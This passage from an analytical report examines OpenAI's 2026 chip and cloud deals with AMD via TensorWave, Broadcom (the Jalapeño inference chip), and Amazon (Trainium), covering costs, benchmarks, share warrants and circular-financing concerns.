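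TensorWave will install Helios racks at several sites in the United States and reserve them for OpenAI. It expects the first capacity in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. Neither company disclosed the price or the locations.

The 457 MW probably counts toward the 6 GW. OpenAI's chief technology officer for compute, Uday Ruddarraju, described the contract as a way to advance the existing AMD partnership. The warrant also allows purchases by approved third parties to count, and the MI455X is an eligible chip. But the companies have not said so outright, and the rules for approving a third party are in the unpublished purchase contract.

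If TensorWave's capacity counts toward the 6 GW, that capacity will make up about 8 percent of the total, and OpenAI will earn AMD shares for GPUs that TensorWave buys and OpenAI only rents.

The capacity would be nearly half of the first gigawatt if OpenAI received no other large deliveries before it. In that case, OpenAI might not earn its first shares until late 2027 or early 2028. It could reach the milestone sooner with capacity from other providers, such as Microsoft and Oracle, which had brought Helios racks online by November. AMD has not published how much of Microsoft's and Oracle's Helios capacity, if any, is for OpenAI.

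The project is very large for TensorWave, which had not deployed anything on this scale before. The company raised $350 million in June, in a round that included AMD's venture arm. At Nvidia's estimate of $60 billion for a 1 GW data center, 457 MW would cost about $27 billion. Even if AMD's systems and TensorWave's buildings cost half as much, the company would need many times what it raised. It says it has secured more than 2 GW of long-term data center capacity, which should help with space and power, but it will still have to finance the GPUs.

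## The custom chip designed with Broadcom

Broadcom is helping OpenAI produce an accelerator that OpenAI designed and has no plans to sell, whereas AMD sells the same GPUs to OpenAI, Meta and other companies. Broadcom, an American chipmaker, also sells networking chips and helps other large technology companies, including Google and Meta, turn their own designs into working accelerators.

### The October 2025 agreement

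On 13 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it and Broadcom would deploy 10 GW of these accelerators, some in OpenAI's own facilities and others in partners' data centers. Broadcom would start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. The companies had signed only a term sheet for the racks.

Fortune (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI, the Broadcom deal included no investment or stock. Unlike the AMD and Cerebras deals, it therefore gives OpenAI no warrant to lower the price, and it brings no investment like the one Nvidia had offered.

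Part of the order later became firmer. In June 2026 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors there was "a contractual commitment to deploy" 1.3 GW in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. That is 13 percent of the 10 GW. Tan did not say what OpenAI would owe if it took less.

Broadcom's role now looks smaller than the announcement suggested. Its CEO, Hock Tan, said "No rack. It's all chips" when an analyst asked in June whether the company would supply racks or chips.

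The companies have not published a price. Another analyst on the call recalled that Broadcom had spoken of earning $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt from custom chip projects. At that rate, the 1.3 GW would bring in $20 billion to $26 billion, and the full 10 GW would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. Tan expected revenue per gigawatt to rise with each new generation of chips.

Nvidia earns about $40 billion from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. OpenAI won't save the whole difference between Nvidia's price and Broadcom's, because Nvidia's covers complete systems and OpenAI has to pay other companies for the parts that Broadcom doesn't sell.

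### Who makes what

At least six companies contribute to the machines built around Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip.

| Company | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Architecture of the chip and the software that runs on it |
| Broadcom | Engineering that turns the architecture into a manufacturable chip; networking chips |
| TSMC | Manufacture of the chip |
| Samsung (probably) | High-bandwidth memory |
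| Celestica | Circuit boards and racks |
| AMD | Host processors |

Axios reported that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for many designers, makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometer process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Like Nvidia's GPUs, the chip depends on TSMC and on scarce memory.

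### Why a large buyer designs its own chip

Nvidia and AMD have to design GPUs for many customers and kinds of work, while OpenAI can leave out whatever it doesn't need. Jalapeño puts most of its calculating power into numbers stored in four bits, which are often precise enough for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* gives its maximum speed as 13.4 quadrillion operations per second with four-bit numbers but 3.4 quadrillion with eight-bit ones. Training usually needs the more precise numbers, so the chip would lose three quarters of its speed or more if it were used for training.

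OpenAI can also design the memory and network for language models. In a GPU, data passes through several layers of shared memory before it reaches the calculating units, and each layer adds a delay. Jalapeño has 64 groups of cores, each with its own nearby section of memory. OpenAI's software places the model's weights and each user's cache next to the cores that use them, so less data crosses the chip.

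With a custom chip, OpenAI also pays Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's, which is somewhat larger. In mid-2026, Broadcom's semiconductor business had a gross margin of about 70 percent, compared with Nvidia's 75 percent, and Broadcom said its custom accelerators had lower margins than its networking chips.

The chip could also help OpenAI negotiate with its other suppliers. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, described Jalapeño as a "credible first-party path" beside other companies' accelerators and said that having a choice of suppliers helps the company "maintain pricing discipline". If Nvidia cut its price by 2 percent to keep a one-gigawatt order, OpenAI would save about $800 million, even if it installed no Jalapeño chips.

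### How many chips it takes to break even

Designing a chip costs roughly the same whether the buyer makes a thousand or a million of them. The basic calculation is:

break-even number of chips = fixed design cost ÷ saving per chip

OpenAI has not published its costs, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the design, test chips and software cost $1 billion, a GPU costs $30,000, and a custom chip that does the same work costs $20,000, including Broadcom's margin. OpenAI would save $10,000 per chip and break even after 100,000 chips.

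For OpenAI, 100,000 chips is a small number. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts the power use of 128 Jalapeño chips and their host processors at roughly 160 kW, or 1.25 kW per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would use 125 MW, and the 1.3 GW planned for 2027 would power about a million chips. The saving on a million chips would be $10 billion, ten times the assumed design cost.

The result changes quickly if the custom chip does less work than the GPU it replaces:

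| Work done by one custom chip, compared with one GPU | Cost of replacing one GPU | Saving per GPU replaced | Custom chips needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20,000 | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| 80% | $25,000 | $5,000 | 250,000 |
| 67% | $30,000 | None | Never breaks even |

If the custom chip had two thirds of the GPU's output, OpenAI would need three custom chips to replace two GPUs, and either set would cost $60,000. With no saving, no production volume could recover the design cost. The chip's performance matters much more than its design cost, at least for a buyer as large as OpenAI.

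The example leaves out electricity and data center space, which favor a chip that does more work per watt. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI is short of data center power rather than money or floor space. If a chip produces 1.5 times as many tokens per watt, a 100 MW site can do the work of a 150 MW site, and OpenAI doesn't have to wait for another grid connection. Such a chip could be worth using even if it cost as much as a GPU.

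OpenAI also has to pay the design cost again for each generation. It is already developing a second and planning a third.

### What can go wrong

OpenAI had to decide what Jalapeño would do long before it could use the chip. According to Shan and colleagues, work began in mid-2024, and most of the first generation's production is due at the end of 2027. When work began, OpenAI had not yet released its first reasoning model, a type that needs much more decoding because it writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. AI agents have since changed the balance between decoding and processing input again, because they repeatedly send long records of their earlier work back to the model.

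OpenAI tried to limit this risk by making the chip less specialized. Jalapeño handles both prefill and decode, and OpenAI does not split the chips into separate groups for the two stages. A fixed split would leave some chips idle whenever the ratio of prompts to answers changed. The choice still surprised Shan and colleagues, because Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs gain a lot from such a split.

OpenAI designed one chip for both prefill and decode, which weakens the case for matching each kind of work to its own chip. The December 2026 partnership between Nvidia and Cerebras instead assigns prefill to GPUs and decode to wafers. Shan and colleagues think separate chips can still be better where demand is large and predictable.

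New models also require new software. A GPU buyer can use programs written by Nvidia and thousands of other developers, but OpenAI has to write nearly everything for Jalapeño. AI has made that work easier. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that the team used Codex to get three open models running well on the chip within two months, although it had not planned to support them.

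A faulty first version could also have been expensive. Correcting a chip means changing the design, then making and testing new samples, which can take many months. In the example above, a million chips a year would save OpenAI more than $800 million a month, so a delay of a few months could cost more than the original design. Jalapeño seems to have avoided this problem, since the first version ran OpenAI's tests at its planned speed and power.

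Jalapeño has no obvious buyer other than OpenAI, because few outsiders could use it without OpenAI's software and support. By contrast, if OpenAI needed fewer Nvidia GPUs, cloud companies could rent them to someone else. OpenAI has not ruled out offering Jalapeño more widely, but expects to have its "hands full" with its own use for a long time, according to *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use* (Roach, 2026).

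### Google's head start

Google began using its first in-house accelerator, the TPU, in 2015. Like Jalapeño, that chip could run trained models but not train them. The second generation, announced in 2017, could do both. Google now has TPUs for both kinds of work (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026).

Google designs its own chips but still buys from Broadcom. In April 2026 the two companies signed a long-term agreement covering several more generations of TPUs and networking equipment. In September Tan said he expected to ship "tens of billions of dollars worth of processors" to Google each year, according to SiliconANGLE, though he expects Google to use other suppliers as well.

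Google also has outside customers for chips it doesn't need itself. Anthropic was due to get more than 1 GW of TPU capacity in 2026 and access to another 5 GW from 2027. Outside demand spreads the design cost over more chips and protects Google if its own needs change. To get the same benefits, OpenAI would first have to build a business supplying its chips to others.

A custom chip program can fail even with ample money and time. Shan and colleagues say that Meta's and Microsoft's programs have not succeeded, despite starting much earlier than OpenAI's. Meta may still catch up, since it has ordered 1 GW of custom chips and networking from Broadcom for delivery from the second half of 2027.

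### How Jalapeño performed in tests

Jalapeño has 216 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and can read 15.4 terabytes per second from it. That is almost twice the bandwidth of Nvidia's B200, which almost doubles the theoretical speed limit for one user. A rack holds 128 chips, and OpenAI can connect 16 racks into a system of 2,048 chips.

In August 2026 OpenAI published results for three open models on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. The prompts were about 8,000 tokens long and the answers about 1,000.

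| Model | Nvidia system | Top speed for one user, Nvidia (tokens per second) | Top speed for one user, Jalapeño (tokens per second) | Jalapeño's peak output per watt, compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 535 | 1,459 | 1.9 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 169 | 700 | 1.7 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 182 | 694 | 1.5 times |

The comparison per watt uses each chip's power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for a GB300 GPU. The result per chip is less impressive, with one Jalapeño at its peak producing about 80 percent as much output as one GB300 GPU on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. Whether Jalapeño saves OpenAI money therefore depends on its price and on how much OpenAI values the power it saves.

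OpenAI also reported much larger advantages, including more than 50 times the output per watt on GPT-OSS when both systems served each user at the GPU's top speed. To reach that speed, the GPU system handled only one request at a time, which is very inefficient, so the figure is relevant to very fast services but not to ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the chip's answers on a mathematics test were as accurate as those from Nvidia chips. But OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the team did not run the whole benchmark independently. The team also had no results for long conversations with agents, which put more strain on memory and networking. This is a serious gap because requests from coding tools are often far longer than the 8,000 tokens in this test.

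Vera Rubin is also a better comparison for Jalapeño than the GB200 and GB300, because most Jalapeño chips will arrive in 2027, and by then OpenAI will be able to buy Vera Rubin systems, which also use HBM4. Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño with the best public results for Vera Rubin, from July 2026. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt but about the same number per dollar.

Jalapeño achieved this without speculative decoding, which Vera Rubin used. Shan and colleagues estimate that the technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, so adding it could make Jalapeño much cheaper to run than Vera Rubin. OpenAI had not yet demonstrated this, and Nvidia was still improving its own software.

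Jalapeño may also compete with Cerebras. Its 694 tokens per second on Kimi K2.5 is about 70 percent of the speed reported for Cerebras on Kimi K2.6, a later version. If OpenAI can offer that speed to many users at once, it will need Cerebras's wafers only for customers who want the fastest service.

### Production and installation by December 2026

OpenAI had working chips by the summer of 2026 but not yet in large numbers. The design went to the factory in November 2025, a step known as tape-out. OpenAI says it took nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues start from the hiring of the first team members in 2024 and count about 16 months, which would still be fast for a first chip.

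OpenAI showed Jalapeño publicly on 24 June 2026. Samples were already running Codex-Spark, the small coding model that OpenAI had first offered on Cerebras's wafers. By late August TSMC was making a second version, which Shan and colleagues expected to do about 25 percent more work per watt than the first.

OpenAI planned to start installing Jalapeño by the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have announced any installation by early December. The companies could still meet their original target of starting in the second half of 2026 with only a small first batch.

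Large-scale production is coming later than OpenAI once planned. In September 2025 the company was aiming for mass production in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Nvidia announce 10-gigawatt partnership for AI infrastructure*. By August 2026, production was scheduled to increase gradually during 2027, Shan and colleagues reported. OpenAI's next goal after the first production chips was 100 MW, enough for about 80,000 chips.

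Broadcom's forecasts for 2027 have held steady. In March, Tan expected OpenAI to deploy more than 1 GW in 2027 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and in June he put the figure at 1.3 GW. But if most of the chips ship late that year, many may not be running until 2028.

Data centers could cause further delays. In September, Tan said that Broadcom could "ship significantly more" chips but worried about whether customers would install them on time (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). He was talking about all of Broadcom's customers, but his concern probably applies to OpenAI, which was still collecting reliability data with its data center partners and working out how to install the racks faster.

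The 2029 deadline looks much harder to meet than the 2027 target. After deploying 1.3 GW in 2027, OpenAI and Broadcom would have to deploy about 8.7 GW over the next two years, more than three times the 2027 amount each year. In June Tan said Broadcom had secured the manufacturing capacity and memory it needed for 2026 and 2027 but was still working on 2028 and 2029.

Broadcom is setting up a program with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 GW of computing through 2028 for AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors would pay for chips that the laboratories might otherwise struggle to afford. Apollo was raising the first $35 billion in June, but Tan did not say how much of it, if any, would pay for Jalapeño.

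## Amazon's Trainium and other chips rented from cloud companies

OpenAI rents much of its computing from cloud companies. Most of them supply Nvidia GPUs. Amazon does too, but it has also agreed to supply about 2 GW of capacity on Trainium, an accelerator it designs itself.

### The November 2025 contract for Nvidia GPUs

OpenAI announced its first large contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shortly after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. The contract is worth $38 billion over seven years, an average of about $5.4 billion a year. It covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which OpenAI planned to use to run ChatGPT and train new models. OpenAI can also add tens of millions of ordinary processors for its AI agents.

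The companies promised "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs. At 1.4 kW each, 200,000 GB300s would use 280 MW and 900,000 would use about 1.3 GW, not counting cooling and other equipment. The contract could be smaller than the 750 MW Cerebras deal or much larger.

OpenAI started using the first machines immediately, and Amazon aimed to install the rest by the end of 2026. Neither company appears to have said whether Amazon was on schedule in early December. Unlike with Vera Rubin, AMD's Helios and Jalapeño, OpenAI did not have to wait for a new chip.

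### The February 2026 expansion

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI committed another $100 billion to Amazon over eight years, bringing its total commitments to the company to $138 billion. The expansion includes 2 GW of Trainium capacity, which is nearly three times the capacity of the Cerebras order and a sixth of the 12 GW that Nvidia counts as OpenAI's existing and planned commitments.

If the whole $100 billion paid for 2 GW running for all eight years, OpenAI would pay $6.25 billion per gigawatt per year, compared with roughly $7 billion to $9 billion under the Cerebras contract. But Amazon will probably install the capacity in stages, which would raise the price for each year of actual use, and some of the money may pay for other services.

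The cloud contract is not public. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes it only as a commercial arrangement "primarily for" AWS cloud services, so it is unclear when each part of the 2 GW is due, whether OpenAI has to pay for capacity it doesn't use, and whether it could take Nvidia GPUs instead of Trainium.

OpenAI has since signed at least one more agreement with AWS. Amazon (2026) listed it among new cloud deals in its third-quarter results but gave no terms.

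### Amazon's $50 billion investment

Amazon also agreed in February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia and SoftBank each contributed $30 billion to the same funding round, which GeekWire reported valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. At that price, Amazon's $50 billion would buy about 6 percent of the company.

The first $15 billion was due on 31 March. Amazon could buy the other $35 billion of shares whenever it liked, but either of two events would oblige it to buy them:

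- OpenAI reached a milestone that Amazon removed from the public copy of the agreement. Amazon would then have five business days to buy all the remaining shares.
- OpenAI listed its shares on a US stock exchange.

Amazon's obligation would have ended if neither had happened by the end of 2028, or if the companies had terminated a separate agreement on offering OpenAI's models through AWS.

Amazon paid much sooner than that. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon told the US securities regulator on 31 July that it had completed the investment. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Amazon paid the last $35 billion in two parts, $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June.

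OpenAI had not gone public, and it had not necessarily reached the secret milestone either. Reaching the milestone would have required Amazon to buy everything within a few days, so the split purchase suggests that Amazon bought at least the first part by choice, unless those few days spanned the end of the quarter. Either way, Amazon can no longer withhold the money if the two companies fall out, while OpenAI still has years of cloud spending ahead of it.

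### What Trainium is

Annapurna, Amazon's chip design group, develops Trainium as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. Although its name suggests training, its strength has been inference. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to answer customers' requests and to generate the practice answers that its models learn from during training.

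Trainium's software has made it less suitable for research on new models. Researchers try many designs and need software that works with all of them, while a company running a finished model needs it to work with only one, which changes slowly. Amazon has been adapting Trainium to run ordinary programs written in PyTorch, the software most researchers use. SemiAnalysis's engineers tried the new software on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks and liked it but hit some bugs, and Chen and Patel called it "nowhere close" to the maturity of Nvidia's software.

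*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 now delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on SemiAnalysis's public inference benchmark. This supports OpenAI's statement in February that the Amazon agreement would lower its costs. However, the benchmark uses open models, and OpenAI's own models may run better or worse on Trainium. Nvidia has also begun shipping Vera Rubin, which it says produces tokens far more cheaply than the GB300's generation.

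OpenAI's commitment also covers Trainium4, which will have more memory, higher memory bandwidth and faster four-bit calculation. Amazon says the chip has already exceeded its performance goals and will launch in 2027. If OpenAI takes much of its 2 GW as Trainium4, most of that capacity can't arrive before 2027.

### What OpenAI runs on Trainium

OpenAI and Amazon named two products that the Trainium capacity would support. One is Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to build and manage teams of AI agents. The other is a "Stateful Runtime Environment", which lets an agent remember earlier work and use other software during a long task.

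The emphasis on stateful services probably reflects OpenAI's obligations to Microsoft. In a stateless service, a program sends a prompt, gets an answer and the connection ends. In February, Microsoft's Azure cloud was still the exclusive provider of OpenAI's stateless services, so Amazon could not have sold them. That restriction seems to have loosened since. By October, Amazon was offering GPT-6 Astra and several other OpenAI models on Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

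The stateful service appears to have reached customers as Bedrock Managed Agents, which was in public preview by the end of October. OpenAI (2026) described it in December as a way to build agents "that maintain context across longer tasks". OpenAI also said its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's in their first six months there.

None of this shows that the models run on Trainium. Amazon could serve them from the Nvidia GPUs it also operates, and customers might not know. It is even less certain that Frontier uses Trainium, because GeekWire reported in February that OpenAI still hosted it on Azure. Trainium might run Frontier's models while Azure runs the rest of the product, but the companies have not explained how they divide the work.

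OpenAI has made a firm commitment to use Trainium, but it and Amazon don't appear to have published how much capacity was ready by December 2026. Amazon's revenue is little help in estimating it, because Amazon doesn't say how much comes from OpenAI, and the payments may start small and grow. At the average rate of the two contracts, OpenAI would pay AWS about $4.5 billion a quarter, roughly a tenth of the $46 billion in sales that AWS reported for the third quarter.

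### Trainium3SR

On 1 December 2026 Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, a system for fast inference that combines Trainium3 with a new SRAM-based chip. Trainium3 handles prefill and the SRAM chip handles decode. The system that Nvidia and Cerebras announced the same day divides the work similarly between GPUs and Cerebras wafers.

Amazon demonstrated the combined system with its own open model, Ergo. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Ergo produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. If each weight takes up one byte, producing 2,200 tokens per second one at a time would require 121 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, as much as 15 Nvidia B200 GPUs have together. Speculative decoding would lower that requirement.

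The peak speed is more than twice the 981 tokens per second reported for Kimi K2.6, a model of similar size, on Cerebras's wafers. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Amazon chose its own test. Still, Amazon now has an alternative to the Cerebras machines it agreed earlier in 2026 to install.

OpenAI doesn't appear to use Trainium3SR so far. Amazon offers it only as a limited preview and plans to add capacity over the next few months. The companies have not said whether OpenAI can use it as part of its 2 GW. If it can, OpenAI would have another source of fast decode besides Cerebras and Nvidia.

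### Google's TPUs and Microsoft's Maia

Google and Microsoft also design accelerators for their own clouds, but OpenAI has not publicly committed to using either company's chips on a scale comparable to the 2 GW of Trainium.

In mid-2025, OpenAI told Reuters that it was testing some of Google's TPUs but had no plans to use them at scale. The purchase that The Information and Bloomberg reported in October 2026 would be a major change, but neither report showed that OpenAI was already running a product on TPUs. Google also has to supply Anthropic, so OpenAI may not be able to get many TPUs quickly.

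When Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 chip in January 2026, it said the chip would run OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and uses them in its own products, such as the Copilot assistant, so it can run them on Maia without OpenAI renting any of the chips. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed any use of Maia for ChatGPT or for training.

### What renting changes

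Amazon pays to design Trainium, have it manufactured and build data centers for it, costs that OpenAI bears itself for Jalapeño. If a batch is faulty or a better chip makes Trainium obsolete, Amazon is left with the hardware. OpenAI gets a second type of chip without having to order enough to recover the cost of designing it, but still has to adapt its models and software.

These costs are large even for Amazon. In the year to September 2026, it spent $42.4 billion more cash than it generated, mainly because of its investment in AI. OpenAI would struggle to raise that much for one supplier's chips on top of its other projects.

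Renting doesn't remove all of OpenAI's risk. It has committed to eight years, so it may have to keep paying even if it needs less computing or finds a cheaper chip. How much of that risk falls on Amazon depends on the cancellation terms, which are secret.

Using Trainium also makes OpenAI more dependent on Amazon. Several cloud companies rent out Nvidia GPUs, so OpenAI could move work between them without rewriting much software. In 2026 only AWS offered Trainium. If Amazon raised its prices or finished its data centers late, OpenAI could move the work elsewhere only by switching to a different kind of chip.

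Amazon plans to sell Trainium directly to customers from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). OpenAI could then put the chips in its own data centers or another company's, but Amazon would still be the only company designing them. Amazon would also have to divide its supply between OpenAI and Anthropic, though it has invested in both and so has no obvious financial reason to neglect either.

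### Cloud suppliers and chip suppliers

OpenAI's chip supply is less varied than its list of cloud companies suggests. Oracle, Microsoft and the AI-focused cloud company CoreWeave mostly provide it with Nvidia's chips.

| Cloud company | Main chips for OpenAI | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | GPUs | Nvidia |
| Oracle | GPUs | Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | GPUs | Nvidia |
| Amazon, November 2025 contract | GB200 and GB300 GPUs | Nvidia |
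| Amazon, February 2026 contract | Trainium3 and Trainium4 | Amazon |
| TensorWave | MI455X GPUs | AMD |
| Cerebras | Wafer-scale engines | Cerebras |

Renting from several cloud companies protects OpenAI against problems at any one of them. If Oracle opened a data center six months late, OpenAI could look for Nvidia GPUs at Microsoft or CoreWeave. But if Nvidia delivered its next chips six months late, all three cloud companies would run short at the same time and compete for whatever Nvidia could ship.

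Microsoft and Oracle are starting to offer chips from other makers, such as AMD, but they have not said how much of that capacity OpenAI will get.

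## Who pays whom, and whether OpenAI can pay

Money and shares move in both directions between OpenAI and most of its chip suppliers. Nvidia and Amazon have bought shares in OpenAI. AMD and Cerebras have given OpenAI warrants to buy their shares, and OpenAI has lent Cerebras about $1 billion. Broadcom is the exception, because OpenAI only pays it for chips.

| Supplier | What OpenAI buys | What else changes hands | Position in late 2026 |
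|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 12 GW, existing and planned | Nvidia invests $30 billion in OpenAI and guarantees up to $105 billion of its payments in Ohio | Investment probably mostly paid by August; guarantees begin with each lease |
| Amazon | $138 billion of cloud services | Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI | Paid in full by 31 July |
| AMD | 1 GW firm, up to 6 GW in total | AMD gives OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares | Nothing vested by 26 September |
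| Cerebras | 750 MW for more than $20 billion | Cerebras gives OpenAI a warrant for up to 33.4 million shares; OpenAI lends Cerebras about $1 billion | First 13 percent of the warrant vested in January |
| Broadcom | Up to 10 GW of custom chips, 1.3 GW of it firm | Nothing | Broadcom is arranging outside finance for AI laboratories' chips |

Nvidia and Amazon paid cash for shares in OpenAI. If the share price was fair, neither gave OpenAI a discount, but OpenAI got money that it might not have raised elsewhere. With a warrant, by contrast, the supplier spends no cash and its other shareholders bear the cost.

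Together, Amazon and Nvidia provided $80 billion of the $110 billion of new investment that OpenAI announced in February 2026.

### The warrants as a discount

Both warrants let OpenAI buy shares for a cent or less, so each works like a rebate paid in shares:

discount = number of shares × share price ÷ contract value

The value of the Cerebras warrant changes with the company's share price. Cerebras valued its shares at $82.02 when it issued the warrant and sold them to the public at $185 in May 2026. *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026) reports that they closed at $105.36 on 4 December.

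| Cerebras share price | Value of the whole warrant | Compared with $20 billion (750 MW) | Compared with $53 billion (2 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $82.02 (December 2025) | $2.7 billion | 14% | 5% |
| $185 (May 2026) | $6.2 billion | 31% | 12% |
| $105.36 (4 December 2026) | $3.5 billion | 18% | 7% |

The price of $82.02 best indicates the discount the companies agreed on. Any later gain or loss for OpenAI is an investment return, although its own order probably helped push the shares up. The shares briefly reached $386.34 on 14 May, and at that price the warrant was worth 65 percent of the contract.

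All the percentages of $20 billion are too high, because that sum covers only 750 MW and OpenAI must buy 2 GW to earn the whole warrant. If the other 1.25 GW cost the same per gigawatt, OpenAI would pay about $53 billion in total, which is the figure used in the last column.

OpenAI may never order the extra capacity. If the shares tied to deliveries were spread evenly over the 2 GW, OpenAI would earn about 8.8 million of them with the first 750 MW. The shares tied to its loan and to Cerebras's market value would bring the total to 18.8 million, worth about $2 billion at the December price, a 10 percent discount on the $20 billion.

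In May, The Information reported that the Cerebras windfall could eventually exceed $5 billion, under the headline "OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers". The headline is accurate for about 30 percent of the warrant, which OpenAI could earn through the loan and a high enough market value. OpenAI gets the rest only as Cerebras delivers capacity, which OpenAI then has to pay for.

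AMD has not published a contract value, so the same calculation needs an assumed price per gigawatt. Nvidia charges about $40 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. At that price, AMD's 6 GW would be worth $240 billion, and at half that price, $120 billion.

| AMD share price | Value of the whole warrant | Compared with $240 billion | Compared with $120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $165 (October 2025) | $26 billion | 11% | 22% |
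| $452.25 (4 December 2026, midday) | $72 billion | 30% | 60% |
| $600 (target for the final portion) | $96 billion | 40% | 80% |

OpenAI can't earn the whole warrant unless AMD's share price reaches $600, so the December row overstates what OpenAI could collect at December's price. The denominator needs no adjustment because the warrant covers all 6 GW.

AMD's discount is much larger than Cerebras's under any of these assumptions. AMD probably didn't intend to give back 40 percent or more of the price. When it signed, the warrant was worth about $26 billion even if OpenAI met every condition, and most of the increase since then came from the rise in AMD's share price.

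OpenAI can't rely on shares to pay for chips, because their price may fall just when it needs the money. AMD's shares dropped from $490.43 to $452.25 by midday on 4 December, after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue target, according to International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall Hits* (2026). The drop cut the value of the full AMD warrant by about $6 billion, and the Cerebras warrant lost nearly $0.8 billion the same day.

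### The charge of circular financing

Amazon has paid OpenAI $50 billion for shares, and OpenAI has committed to pay Amazon $138 billion for cloud services. Amazon counts OpenAI's payments as revenue, although some of that money may have come from Amazon in the first place. Critics of such circular financing warn that suppliers' sales may overstate demand for computing, and that if OpenAI failed, a supplier would lose both its customer and its investment.

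The usual reply, that the investment covers only part of the bill, is convincing for Nvidia's stake but less so for Amazon's. Nvidia's $30 billion is about 6 percent of the price of 12 GW at $40 billion per gigawatt, though the share would be higher for older, cheaper systems. Amazon's $50 billion is 36 percent of what OpenAI has agreed to spend with it.

The AMD and Cerebras warrants fit the description less well, because neither supplier gives OpenAI cash to spend. OpenAI could still sell the shares and use the proceeds to buy more chips. With its loan to Cerebras, OpenAI is financing its own supplier.

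A second reply is that people and businesses pay to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Businesses provided more than half of it. Because this revenue comes from OpenAI's customers, suppliers' money can't directly explain its growth.

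But those customers don't cover OpenAI's costs. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. That puts costs at about $20.9 billion, of which customers paid 48%. Investors, including suppliers, have to provide the rest. OpenAI had also cut its prices, so some of the demand may depend on prices it can't afford to keep. It could instead be selling answers at a profit and losing money on research and training, in which case higher sales would eventually cover its costs.

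Demand for OpenAI's products is also different from demand for AI. In April, City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* argued that demand was shifting to competitors, not slowing. ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI sites had fallen from 86.7 percent to 64.5 percent in a year. If a user moves from ChatGPT to a rival, the rival needs more chips, and Nvidia or Amazon may sell them. The same objection partly applies to those sales, though, because both companies have also invested in Anthropic.

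Share prices give some evidence that losses would spread. On 4 December CoreWeave, which rents Nvidia chips to OpenAI, fell 12 percent, AMD fell 8 percent and Broadcom fell almost as much (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*). Prior reported that Cerebras fell almost 18 percent and Oracle more than 9 percent. SoftBank, which had been up 15 percent in Tokyo, ended the day down 7 percent.

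Nvidia's 7.8 percent fall is harder to interpret. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) linked it to a report that the company would file its quarterly accounts late. Senators had also just questioned Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had by then reinstated as chief executive, about chips diverted to China.

A fall in share prices reflects investors' fears and doesn't show that anyone has failed to pay. Some suppliers are also more exposed than others. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and buys from several of the same suppliers, rose 4 percent that day. Investors apparently expected OpenAI's trouble to hurt its suppliers without destroying demand for Anthropic's products.

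### What OpenAI has committed to spend

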